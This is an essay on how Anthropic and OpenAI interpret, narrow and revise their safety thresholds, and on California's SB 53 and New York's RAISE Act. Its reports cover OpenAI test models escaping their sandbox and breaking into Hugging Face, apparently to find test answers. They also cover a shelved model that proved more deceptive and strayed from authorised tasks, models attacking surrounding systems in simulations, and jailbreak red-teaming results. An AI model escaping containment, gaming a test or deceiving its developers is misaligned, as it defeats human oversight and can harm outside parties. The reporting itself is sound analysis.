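On 14 May 2025, version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy narrowed the range of attackers that the ASL-3 security standard had to protect against. The standard had previously exempted only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees working for a foreign state. The new version exempted all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the first time later that month.

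Anthropic argued that the threats behind the standard did not require protection against such people. For biological weapons, it said the danger was large numbers of users gaining access to an unguarded model, which a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards) was more likely to cause than a theft. It added that few employees could steal a model anyway. At the threshold for AI research, the concern was that a model might sabotage the company from inside, which doesn't require anyone to steal it.

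This argument is reasonable but incomplete. An employee who stole the weights and published them would also give many people access to an unguarded model, so the argument depends on how few employees could do this and how likely they are to try. Whatever the argument's merits, changing a definition just as the requirement that relies on it takes effect invites suspicion and calls for an explanation.

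Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewrite of the policy, has said that Anthropic staff disagreed about what ASL-3 security required. Some thought it had to stop even technical employees with authorised access to the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time Anthropic had. Others thought the standard was lower, in which case the company probably met it without some of the special controls it had built. If so, Anthropic settled the ambiguity in version 2.2 in favour of the reading it could satisfy. That reading may have been sensible, but a company needs to settle such questions long before the result depends on them.

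### Tests that no longer settle anything

When Anthropic activated ASL-3, it could no longer argue convincingly that its model was below the biological weapons threshold, but it had not established that the model had crossed it. Anthropic calls this the "zone of ambiguity". Its models now pass most of the biology tests that staff can run quickly, so the results no longer support a claim that the risk is low. They don't show that the risk is high either, because a model that answers questions about viruses may still be little use to a novice doing lab work.

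Better evidence takes time to gather. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. By the time such a study ends, the company has more powerful models, so the results apply to a model that matters less.

Capability measurements can also be imprecise. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates the length of software task that a model can complete half the time, where length is the time a human expert would need. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5 hours to 66 hours.

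Suppose a framework called for new safeguards once this figure passed 40 hours, or one working week. The data would be consistent with a model far below the threshold or far above it, so a developer could truthfully emphasize the first possibility and a critic the second. The top of the interval is about 13 times the bottom, or 3.7 doublings. METR found in 2025 that the measure had been doubling roughly every seven months. At that rate, the interval covers more than two years of progress, and even at twice that rate it would cover more than a year.

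Because the measurements are so noisy, the result depends largely on the burden of proof. If safeguards start only when testers show that a model has crossed the threshold, the whole interval must lie above 40 hours, and a developer benefits from imprecise tests. If safeguards start when testers cannot rule out a crossing, only the top of the interval must exceed 40 hours. Opus 4.6 would have triggered safeguards under this second rule, and the developer would have needed more precise tests to avoid them. Anthropic followed a similar rule for biological weapons in May 2025. The drawback is that harmless models will sometimes trigger safeguards, which a company tolerates more easily when the safeguards are cheap.

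### Judging whether Claude could replace a researcher

The thresholds for AI research were even harder. A model that can do AI research could speed up the development of its successors, and Anthropic feared that progress would then outpace its testing. From March 2025 there were two levels. A model reached AI R&D-4 if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic", and AI R&D-5 if it could dramatically speed up model scaling.

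On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI R&D-4 capability threshold. It added that confidently ruling out the threshold was becoming harder and now required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had given the same warning in the system cards (the technical reports that accompany each release) for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to write an affirmative case, a document that identifies the main risks of a model pursuing its own goals and explains how the company has reduced them. Anthropic still published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

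On a generous reading, Anthropic kept a promise it made when it launched Opus 4.5. It had promised such reports so that it would not have to rely on its own doubtful judgement, and this one covered much of what an affirmative case would have covered. On a suspicious reading, a company that prepares as if it had crossed a threshold while stating that it hasn't keeps control of what counts as crossing it. The stakes at this level were modest because the main security requirement was ASL-3, which Anthropic already had in place, but they were much higher at AI R&D-5.

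Two weeks later the question lapsed, because Anthropic abolished AI R&D-4.

### The rewrite of February 2026

Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, replaced the whole structure. Anthropic gave three reasons. The zone of ambiguity made it hard to convince anyone outside the company that a threshold mattered, governments had become less interested in regulating AI, and the safeguards for the higher levels were nearly impossible for one company to achieve alone. On the last point, Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which described its own top security standard, SL5, as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily, but said this would have undermined the policy's intent.

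Anthropic also argues in the policy that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It therefore now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. ASL-3 protections for models that could help novices make known weapons remain in the first group, while security strong enough to resist most state-backed thieves has moved to the second.

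Karnofsky's account of the change describes pressure on the company's judgements about its models. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the most demanding thresholds within about two years. Declaring that a model had crossed one would have required the company to pause or slow down alone. Karnofsky thought this would greatly harm Anthropic and do the public little good, and felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track. Karnofsky does not believe the company made any unreasonable calls, but objects that the pressure existed and was likely to grow.

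I know of no better testimony for this kind of pressure in AI, though it comes from someone who is arguing for a position.

Karnofsky wanted to drop the old commitments, and saying that they distorted judgement helped his case. But it is also an awkward admission for a company insider, because it casts doubt on every earlier finding that a model fell short of a threshold.

The shading window is √(2P/k). Outside checks narrow it by raising k, while Version 3.0 mostly lowers P, the burden of crossing the threshold. If P falls from 8 to 2 while k stays at 1, the window shrinks from 4 points to 2, and the company's statements about its models should become more honest. The drawback is that crossing the threshold now triggers much less.

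### Whether the rewrite moved the target

Critics responded that Anthropic had simply changed the standard it had to meet. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) concluded that the company had "almost no meaningful commitments" left about releasing models. Mowshowitz observed that Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety but decides for itself what counts as one.

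According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic removed the language implying a pause and the safeguards specified two levels ahead. It replaced the two thresholds for AI research with one, set at roughly the old AI R&D-5, and so dropped the promise of an affirmative case at the lower level. It also removed radiological and nuclear risks without explanation. Williams and Freund also note additions, including a new category for sabotage by AI systems and a promise to make a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguard where the cost is comparable.

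At first they disliked the update, mainly because they thought dropping the pause made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They also worried that companies which had copied the original policy would now drop the pause too, without adopting what the update added. On reflection they favoured the update on balance. They had never thought a pause very likely, and the escape clause had always made it conditional. A company that kept the promise and then used the escape clause would have had a reason to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small, whether or not it was. They preferred an open change to a commitment that nobody would honour. But Anthropic would still be "grading its own homework", and they suggested promises it could have kept easily, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain level.

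The critics are right that Anthropic moved the target when it replaced a promise to keep risk acceptable or stop with a promise to explain itself. Whether this is metric management depends on whether the old promise could still have served its purpose. Anthropic publicly announced and explained the change, unlike a company that quietly persuades analysts to lower their forecasts. Still, when a company withdraws a promise as the time to keep it approaches, outsiders have little reason to rely on its next one, even if its arguments for withdrawing are sound.

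### Thresholds after the rewrite

Anthropic has kept adjusting the wording. Version 3.0 set the AI research threshold at a model that could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Readers asked whether this meant doubling the rate of AI progress or the productivity of researchers, and in April Anthropic specified in version 3.1 that it meant AI progress. The two are very different, because doubling research effort does not necessarily double progress.

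In July, version 3.4 addressed whether AI would cross the threshold by merely offsetting a slowdown in progress. Progress is usually measured in multiples. If computing power grows threefold in a year and training methods become three times as efficient, the combined gain is ninefold, and doubling the rate of progress means an 81-fold gain in a year. Suppose a chip shortage would have cut the yearly gain to threefold, but AI researchers working alongside human ones bring it back to ninefold. AI has doubled the rate of progress compared with what would have happened without it, but the rate is no higher than before the shortage. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, which is meant to catch progress that feeds on itself, because the AI-driven gains might keep offsetting a slowdown without runaway progress.

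The reasoning is sound, but both changes narrowed what would count as crossing the threshold, which still depends on estimating how fast AI would have advanced without AI's help. Under the revised text, a model also crosses the threshold if it could replace Anthropic's entire research and engineering staff at no more than five times the cost.

The critics' best example is the change that version 3.3 made in May to the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. The threshold had covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors, and it now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, so that a well-funded team could do without one of the few hundred specialists it would otherwise have to recruit. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's August risk report acknowledged that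 its models may give relevant threat actors significant uplift, but concluded that they do not meet the new threshold.

Anthropic said that the new wording tracks the threat better, and it is more definite than the vague "significantly help." But under the old wording these models would at least have been in the ambiguous zone, where Anthropic had said in February that its practice was to apply the safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic changed the wording a few months before reporting a result that might have met the old threshold.

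### Risk Reports

Under version 3.0, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, assessing the danger from all its public models and from the more worrying internal ones. Karnofsky expected these reports to be franker than the old assessments, because a bad rating would no longer force the company to stop.

Anthropic raised two of the four risk ratings in its August 2026 report, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The risk from misaligned models went from "very low" to "low". The rating for known chemical and biological weapons also rose, after Anthropic publicly disclosed that it had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in its classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. The Next Web reported that 133 million contractor chats ran with the bioweapon filters off. These filters were part of the protection that Anthropic had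 announced in May 2025, so the company had claimed to meet a standard that it did not fully meet. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi admitted having wrongly doubted the value of these reports, since Anthropic had disclosed alarming things that it could have kept quiet.

Anthropic kept its rating for automated research at "low", but with less confidence than before. Claude now writes a large majority of the code that goes into the company's products. Anthropic estimates that its research is significantly faster as a result, but not yet twice as fast. Its clearest tests no longer show improvement because the models already score near the maximum. The rating therefore depends increasingly on staff estimating their own speed, which people do poorly even when nothing depends on the answer.

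Anthropic's decision about whether a model has crossed the research threshold still has consequences. If the company concludes that a model has crossed it and redacts important parts of the report, an outside reviewer must examine the report. If Anthropic also has a clear lead over its rivals, it has promised to delay development until it can make a strong case for safety. These commitments leave some pressure to manage the metrics behind the decision, though less than before.

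METR reviewed the automated research section of the first report, in February, with access to passages missing from the public version. It published a second review to cover the changes it expected Anthropic to make (METR, 2026). Since April, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees who help oversee the company, has been able to demand an external review of any Risk Report, but it had not done so by August, according to The Next Web.

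### Goals that Anthropic sets and grades

The rewrite also created the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, most with target dates. Anthropic later announces whether it has met them, much as companies issue earnings guidance and then report results. The goals are not binding, but they are supposed to be ambitious and achievable, and Anthropic promises to "strive to avoid" weakening a goal merely because it can't meet it.

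A profit forecast is eventually checked against an audited figure, whereas Anthropic judges its own work on the Roadmap. The Roadmap does have one advantage over profit guidance, because Anthropic archives the earlier wording of each goal in *Previous goals*. Anyone can compare the first version of a goal with the last, as Cheng and colleagues compared analysts' first forecasts with their final ones. The table covers every goal that Anthropic had closed by 19 October 2026.

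| Goal | First target date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Choose and start ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Met by 2 April |
| Write an internal report on how long to keep customer data | 1 April 2026 | Met on 29 March |
| Plan and cost an isolated, highly secure research environment | 15 May 2026 | Date moved to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" |
| Build a prototype that verifies which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Met |
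| Publish a roadmap for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Declared met on 8 July |
| Build an internal method for finding jailbreaks that matches outside hackers | 1 January 2027 | Met on 6 October 2026 |
| Check systematically that training follows Claude's constitution | 1 October 2026 | Retired on 19 October |

Anthropic met six of the seven goals under their final wording and dates, but clearly met about four under their original wording and dates. It has not described any goal as missed. Seven is a small number and some of the slippage is trivial, but the changes make Anthropic's record look better, just as companies' results look better after they persuade analysts to lower their forecasts.

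Anthropic changed the date in the third row on 5 May, ten days before the deadline. It explained that it had moved people to a broader programme of security improvements, which it thought would do more good. Early discussions had also made it doubt that isolated networks were practical within a year or two. Both are good reasons to change a plan, but an outsider cannot tell whether Anthropic changed the date for these reasons or because the work was running late. When Anthropic graded the work in October, it had built prototypes and an inventory of the controls it needed, but had put little effort into the matching physical security that the goal mentioned.

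The jailbreak goal is the most impressive success, and Anthropic had expressed only "moderate confidence" in meeting it. The company ran an automated system against three generations of its classifiers on eight questions, and compared the results with the best attempts by outsiders it pays to find jailbreaks. The system did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other, and it took one or two days where the outsiders had taken weeks or months. The original goal covered chemical and biological weapons, while the comparison covered only biological ones, and it was Anthropic itself that judged the system's findings more substantial overall. Even with those qualifications, it is hard to see the result as skewed in the company's favor.

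### The goal that Anthropic retired

Claude's constitution is a published document describing how Anthropic wants its models to behave. In February the company said it would keep the public version current, check a sample of its training data against the constitution, and test its own methods for assessing how models behave. Confidence in this goal, too, was mostly moderate.

In July Anthropic changed its promised deadline for updating the public constitution from 90 days after a relevant internal change to 90 days after deploying a model trained on the changed version. The company called this a clarification. The new deadline is later because Anthropic has to train a model on the revision before deploying it. If staff revise the document in January and deploy a model trained on the revision in May, the public version is due in August instead of April.

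In October, 18 days after the target date, Anthropic retired the whole goal. It had kept the constitution public and up to date, and had used research into the models' internal workings in its assessments. It had tested its methods on deliberately misaligned models, though "not as extensively as we had intended". It had stopped routinely checking training data because the checks found nothing that existing reviews had missed. A later check on another sample also found nothing.

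When a check finds nothing, the data may be clean or the check may be poor. The old environmental audits in Gujarat also produced reassuring results year after year. Anthropic could test its process by planting some data that violate the constitution and seeing whether the process catches them. Nothing in its announcement suggests that it did so.

Anthropic might well be right to spend the effort elsewhere. But by its own account of the testing, it missed at least part of this goal, and calling the goal "retired" softens that. The policy requires Risk Reports to cover any failure to meet a goal, so the next one will show whether Anthropic describes the outcome more plainly.

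Some goals are also very hard to miss. After writing its report on customer data, Anthropic was due either to set a new goal or to announce that it wouldn't, and it announced that it wouldn't. By 15 January 2027, it is due to publish either a proposal on controlling the pace of AI development or an explanation of why it decided against one. Karnofsky has said that the company chose goals by asking the staff involved whether they thought them doable. That is a sensible way to get work done, but it means outsiders can learn little from a high pass rate. The stated confidence levels are more useful because, if Anthropic keeps publishing them, readers will eventually be able to check whether it achieves the goals it calls likely more often than those it calls uncertain.

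### When Anthropic chose the costlier course

Anthropic's activation of ASL-3 in May 2025 counts against the claim that it manages its metrics. The evidence was ambiguous, and the company could easily have defended a finding that the model was below the threshold. It chose the finding that cost it money, which a company intent on shading its results would not have done.

Anthropic's precautionary use of ASL-3 counts for something, but the burden was moderate. The company has said that it could implement ASL-3 at a reasonable cost to its operations, and that this might not be true of higher levels. It was therefore under little pressure to shade the result. The case shows that Anthropic will accept a precautionary reading when the safeguards are manageable, but it falls well short of showing that the company would have accepted one that led to a pause. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy,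 so that will not be tested.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic had decided that the next generation needed better alignment and security than the company had at the time, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

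Delaying a frontier model is expensive for a company of Anthropic's size, and a developer concerned only with appearances could have improved them for less money. But the delay doesn't show that thresholds work, because no threshold in the policy required it. Anthropic had stated explicitly in version 3.1 that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. The company will also judge its own progress. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei may extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

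The delay may also have cost Anthropic less than it appears. According to Nolan, shares in the company, which had begun trading that month, rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's share price is weak evidence, particularly after a weekend of rumours that the company had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. But if investors reward visible caution, a company has a reason to announce pauses as well as to avoid them, and the size of a pause becomes another published number it has a reason to manage.

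Critics thought this number too small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called the essay a step in the right direction but argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, objected to another promise in the essay, that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on improving later models. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

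The 14-day wait is easy to check in principle, since it involves a date and a list of projects instead of a judgement about what a model can do. But someone outside the company would need to see the records, and Anthropic would still decide which models count as advancing the frontier.

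## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and laws on published promises

Anthropic rewrote its policy before any model required it to pause. OpenAI kept a similar rule until the summer of 2026, when one of its models reached the highest level in its framework. The wording of such rules has mattered more since January 2026, when California became able to fine large developers for breaking their own published frameworks.

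### High, Critical and the rival clause

OpenAI first published its framework in December 2023. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own development. Each area has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model at High makes known routes to severe harm significantly easier, and a model at Critical creates unprecedented ones. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars.

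| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Ability in cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help, or carries out novel attacks from a general instruction |
| Ability in AI research | Equals a mid-career engineer as assistant to every OpenAI researcher | Fully automates the research |
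| When safeguards are due | Before release, with security controls during development | During development |
| If OpenAI lacks them | No release | "Halt further development" until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard |

OpenAI runs automated tests on each new model and decides in advance which scores would suggest that the model has crossed a capability threshold. This prevents the crudest kind of metric management, deciding what counts as a high score after seeing the results. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, weighs the scores with other evidence and recommends safeguards. The company's top executives accept or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions. Outside evaluators take part when OpenAI thinks a release warrants it.

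According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had said before April 2025 that it would not release a model with more than "medium" risk. It can now release a model rated High if the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The old rating already took safeguards into account, so this is a smaller change than it appears, but nobody outside the company can tell how much protection is sufficient. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the new version clearly better, but concluded that it "isn't much of a commitment" because it sets no level of assurance.

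The April 2025 version also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also publicly acknowledge the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

The last condition is weak if the rival has almost no safeguards. Two developers with the same clause could not undercut each other, but a third without one could lead both to lower their safeguards. The requirement to announce the change is more useful because it gives outsiders something to check. OpenAI did not invoke the clause in any of its published explanations of the decisions below.

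### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and applied its High cybersecurity safeguards for the first time. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. OpenAI treated the model as High even though it could have used that uncertainty to avoid the rating.

For a model rated High in cybersecurity, the framework's list of safeguards includes protection against a misaligned model (one that pursues aims its developer didn't intend) before large-scale use inside the company. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, complained that OpenAI had not put this protection in place. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require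 the protection only when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work through a long series of actions without human direction, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy.

The phrase appears in the framework's description of the risk, but the requirement printed beside it does not include that condition. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". OpenAI's account of what it meant is believable, since a model that cannot act alone for long is less likely to sabotage its developer, but the critics' reading of the text is plainer.

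The evidence on autonomy was thin. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust tests or thresholds for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies. In simulated networks, the model completed 80% of the attack scenarios, compared with 53% for its predecessor, and OpenAI saw signs of "improved long-horizon autonomy". US government testers watched the model make progress on hard tasks for tens of hours. However, the security company Irregular found that it solved none of the challenges in a test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks.

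OpenAI therefore applied different burdens of proof to two capabilities of the same model. It treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that out, but as lacking long-range autonomy because it had no evidence to the contrary. If it had taken the cautious approach to both, the disputed safeguards would have applied, and OpenAI probably could not have met the requirement. It had been monitoring the model's internal use for months, but only after the fact, and it said this would not have been adequate for a formal report on the risks of internal use.

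This is the clearest sign of metric management in OpenAI's record, because the company settled an ambiguity in its own favour when the other reading would have put it in breach. That doesn't prove bad faith, and critics could object only because OpenAI published its interpretation with the model. But the company could have settled the question months earlier, when no release depended on the answer.

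The test for sufficient safeguards was also flexible. Hired attackers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests, and found six. The UK's AI Security Institute developed one in about ten hours. The Safety Advisory Group still concluded that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk, reasoning mainly that jailbreaks are hard to discover and that OpenAI can detect users who succeed and fix the gap. That argument may be right, but the framework doesn't specify how many jailbreaks would make the safeguards insufficient.

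### A breakout and a pause

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of the company's test environment. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes a test of hacking ability, run with OpenAI's safety filters switched off. The models found a previously unknown flaw in a service that fetched software packages, and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently because they reasoned that it might hold the answers to the test. Hugging Face stopped the attack days before OpenAI linked it to the company's testing.

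In a letter sent on behalf of several states, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) complained that OpenAI had never confirmed that the environment it meant to be isolated actually was. It is unclear whether the safeguards disputed in February would have prevented the breakout, which involved newer models in a test rather than in everyday internal use, but they were meant for this kind of event. OpenAI later acknowledged that it had not monitored all training and test runs in which models could use tools.

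Meanwhile OpenAI was preparing a stronger model, Astra. Its own statements confirm both the Critical rating and the pause in training.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, and paused work on the model that did not meet new security controls |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its latest models, with its largest planned run still on hold |
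| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical, and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

It is less clear that the threshold caused the pause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave both the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said the two-week pause had followed the incident and served to harden the company's training systems. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had told reporters the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident. It also described the pause as OpenAI's first over safety.

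OpenAI also did not follow the framework in the most literal sense. The framework required it to halt further development until it had specified a Critical standard, and in 2025 OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model got that far. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting the document on 18 August. Some work on Astra continued throughout, under controls that OpenAI had drawn up in the meantime. OpenAI obeyed its rule if those controls count as the missing standard, but it also decided whether they counted. The release came 27 days after the first public warning.

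The limit still had an effect. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research, and it estimated that monitoring used computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored work used. At launch it restricted Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. It also issued the August warning on preliminary results, although it could have waited for better ones.

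After those results, OpenAI could hardly have denied that Astra was Critical. The model scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recent flaws, and Astra found and used two other flaws that nobody had reported. Astra also built an attack that took over a computer when its browser opened a file. The model was so far over the limit that understating its results would not have been worthwhile, so the case is weak evidence of how OpenAI handles close calls. GPT-5.3-Codex was a close call, and OpenAI chose the convenient answer on autonomy.

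A Critical rating can also help sell a model, since it signals that the model is powerful. The finding that the safeguards were sufficient therefore matters more than the rating, and OpenAI made that finding using its own tests. In a set of jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in twelve requests to Astra still got through this layer of protection. In simulations that tempted models to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing their task, Sol attacked them 56% of the time and Astra never did.

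### The model that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI next withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, over safety worries (Hale, 2026, *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*). Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

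Of the three decisions, this is the best evidence of a limit that held. OpenAI had already announced one model in the series as a breakthrough, and its rivals were releasing their own models. The company could probably have argued that the results were acceptable, because a test of deception leaves more room for interpretation than a working attack on a browser.

But the limit was an internal standard for alignment, not one of the framework's published capability thresholds. Outsiders don't know how far the model fell short, or whether OpenAI had applied the same standard to earlier models. The delay was also fairly short, because GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that month, said that stricter requirements were slowing the company's releases.

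### Fines for breaking one's own promise

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage, so it covers much smaller disasters than OpenAI's framework does. Developers can change their frameworks but must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

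The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about compliance with the framework. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. If Anthropic reasonably believed that its bioweapon filters covered the contractor chats, for example, saying so would probably not violate the law. The exemption does not apply to the duty to comply, so a developer that honestly believes it is following its framework can still break the law by failing to follow it.

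Only the state attorney general can sue, and each violation carries a penalty of at most $1 million, a limit also reported by TensorFeed, a technology news site. An earlier draft included annual outside audits, starting in 2030, of whether developers followed their own protocols, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The legislature dropped the audits, so the attorney general relies mostly on what developers publish and on employee whistleblowers, whom the law protects.

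New York's RAISE Act is similar. Under the terms Governor Kathy Hochul announced when she signed it in December 2025, large developers must publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act was due to take effect on 1 January 2027, so there is no enforcement to study yet.

California does not appear to have fined anyone under SB 53 either. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation into GPT-5.3-Codex. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". KQED found that the Hugging Face break-in did not have to be reported under the law, which requires reports only of incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes tests of the kind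 OpenAI was running. Attorney General Rob Bonta did announce an investigation into the hack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

OpenAI has since asked California for a stricter law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In June it had proposed writing SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois bill into federal law, according to the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. A developer could support such laws out of concern for safety, or because it already meets the requirements and wants its rivals to bear the same costs.

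### Why liability favours vague promises

SB 53 penalizes a developer for breaking its promises but hardly regulates what it promises. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer can write either "we will test every model for at least six weeks" or "we will test every model adequately", and that each year it has a 10% chance of cutting a test short. If it does, the attorney general can prove a breach of the specific promise 90% of the time and of the vague one 10% of the time.

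With a fine of $1 million, the specific promise costs the developer an expected $90,000 a year and the vague one $10,000. The $80,000 difference is trivial to a company of this size, so the fine alone should have little influence on how it writes its framework. It should also have little influence on whether the company keeps the promise, since delaying a release would cost far more. But if a proven breach also costs the company $199 million in lawsuits and lost customers, the expected costs rise to $18 million and $2 million a year, and a company lawyer has a good reason to delete "six weeks".

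A developer can also promise less than it expects to deliver, such as two weeks of testing when it plans six, much as companies issue deliberately low profit forecasts. Such a promise will protect almost nobody, even though the developer will almost never break it.

Legal risk seems to discourage companies from making specific promises in their profit forecasts. *The Effect of Legal Environment on Voluntary Disclosure* (Baginski, Hassell and Kimbrough, 2002) compared companies in the US with companies in Canada, where shareholders sued less. The Canadian companies issued forecasts more often, and their forecasts were more precise and looked further ahead. This pattern fits the explanation, though the two countries differ in other ways.

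The opposing argument is that even a precise promise is worth little without a penalty. OpenAI's critics could make a legal complaint in February only because SB 53 made the framework binding. A developer that wants customers and regulators to trust it might even prefer a specific promise with a penalty, because a careless rival could not afford to copy it. That argument holds only if the penalty is larger than $1 million and the attorney general can see what happens inside the company.

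### One policy for the law, another for the company

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which is now its official framework under SB 53. The Preparedness Framework remains the company's own policy and in some cases goes further than the law. The new document sorts cyber ability into three tiers, and the top one repeats the Critical threshold almost word for word. But it does not require OpenAI to halt development at that tier. It also omits the requirement at the centre of the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, which was to protect against misaligned models before large-scale internal use.

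If a similar dispute arose today, the Midas Project would have a harder case. It would have to argue that the two documents belong together, which OpenAI partly supports by writing that together they describe its practices. The ban on misleading statements also covers a developer's statements about managing catastrophic risk in general, wherever they appear. But the August pause, the most expensive safety measure OpenAI has announced, was based on a policy that the company no longer names as its framework under the law.

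Anthropic had divided its promises in the same way, as the training company Enterprise DNA also noted. In December 2025, days before SB 53 took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Two months later it removed the pause commitment from the voluntary policy. If only the compliance framework is legally binding, Anthropic could make that change without altering its legal duties. A suspicious reader would say that both companies limit their enforceable documents to modest promises and leave the ambitious ones in policies they are free to change.

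Companies may have innocent reasons for writing a separate document for regulators. California and the EU define catastrophic risk and the models they cover differently, and none of their definitions matches the companies' own. A single document for regulators is also easier to check than a policy that mixes legal duties with research plans. If a company had to treat every sentence of its safety policy as binding, it might delete the experimental parts. OpenAI's separate document is also stronger than its Preparedness Framework in some ways. It covers harmful manipulation, which the Framework dropped in 2025, and adopts the law's lower threshold for what counts as a catastrophe.

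The innocent explanation is probably true but incomplete, and the incentive remains whatever the companies intended. California could require a developer to list every promise in its voluntary policy that is missing from its legally required framework, much as American companies that report an adjusted profit must show how it differs from the official figure. Readers would then know which promises the state can enforce.

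### Consumer and securities law

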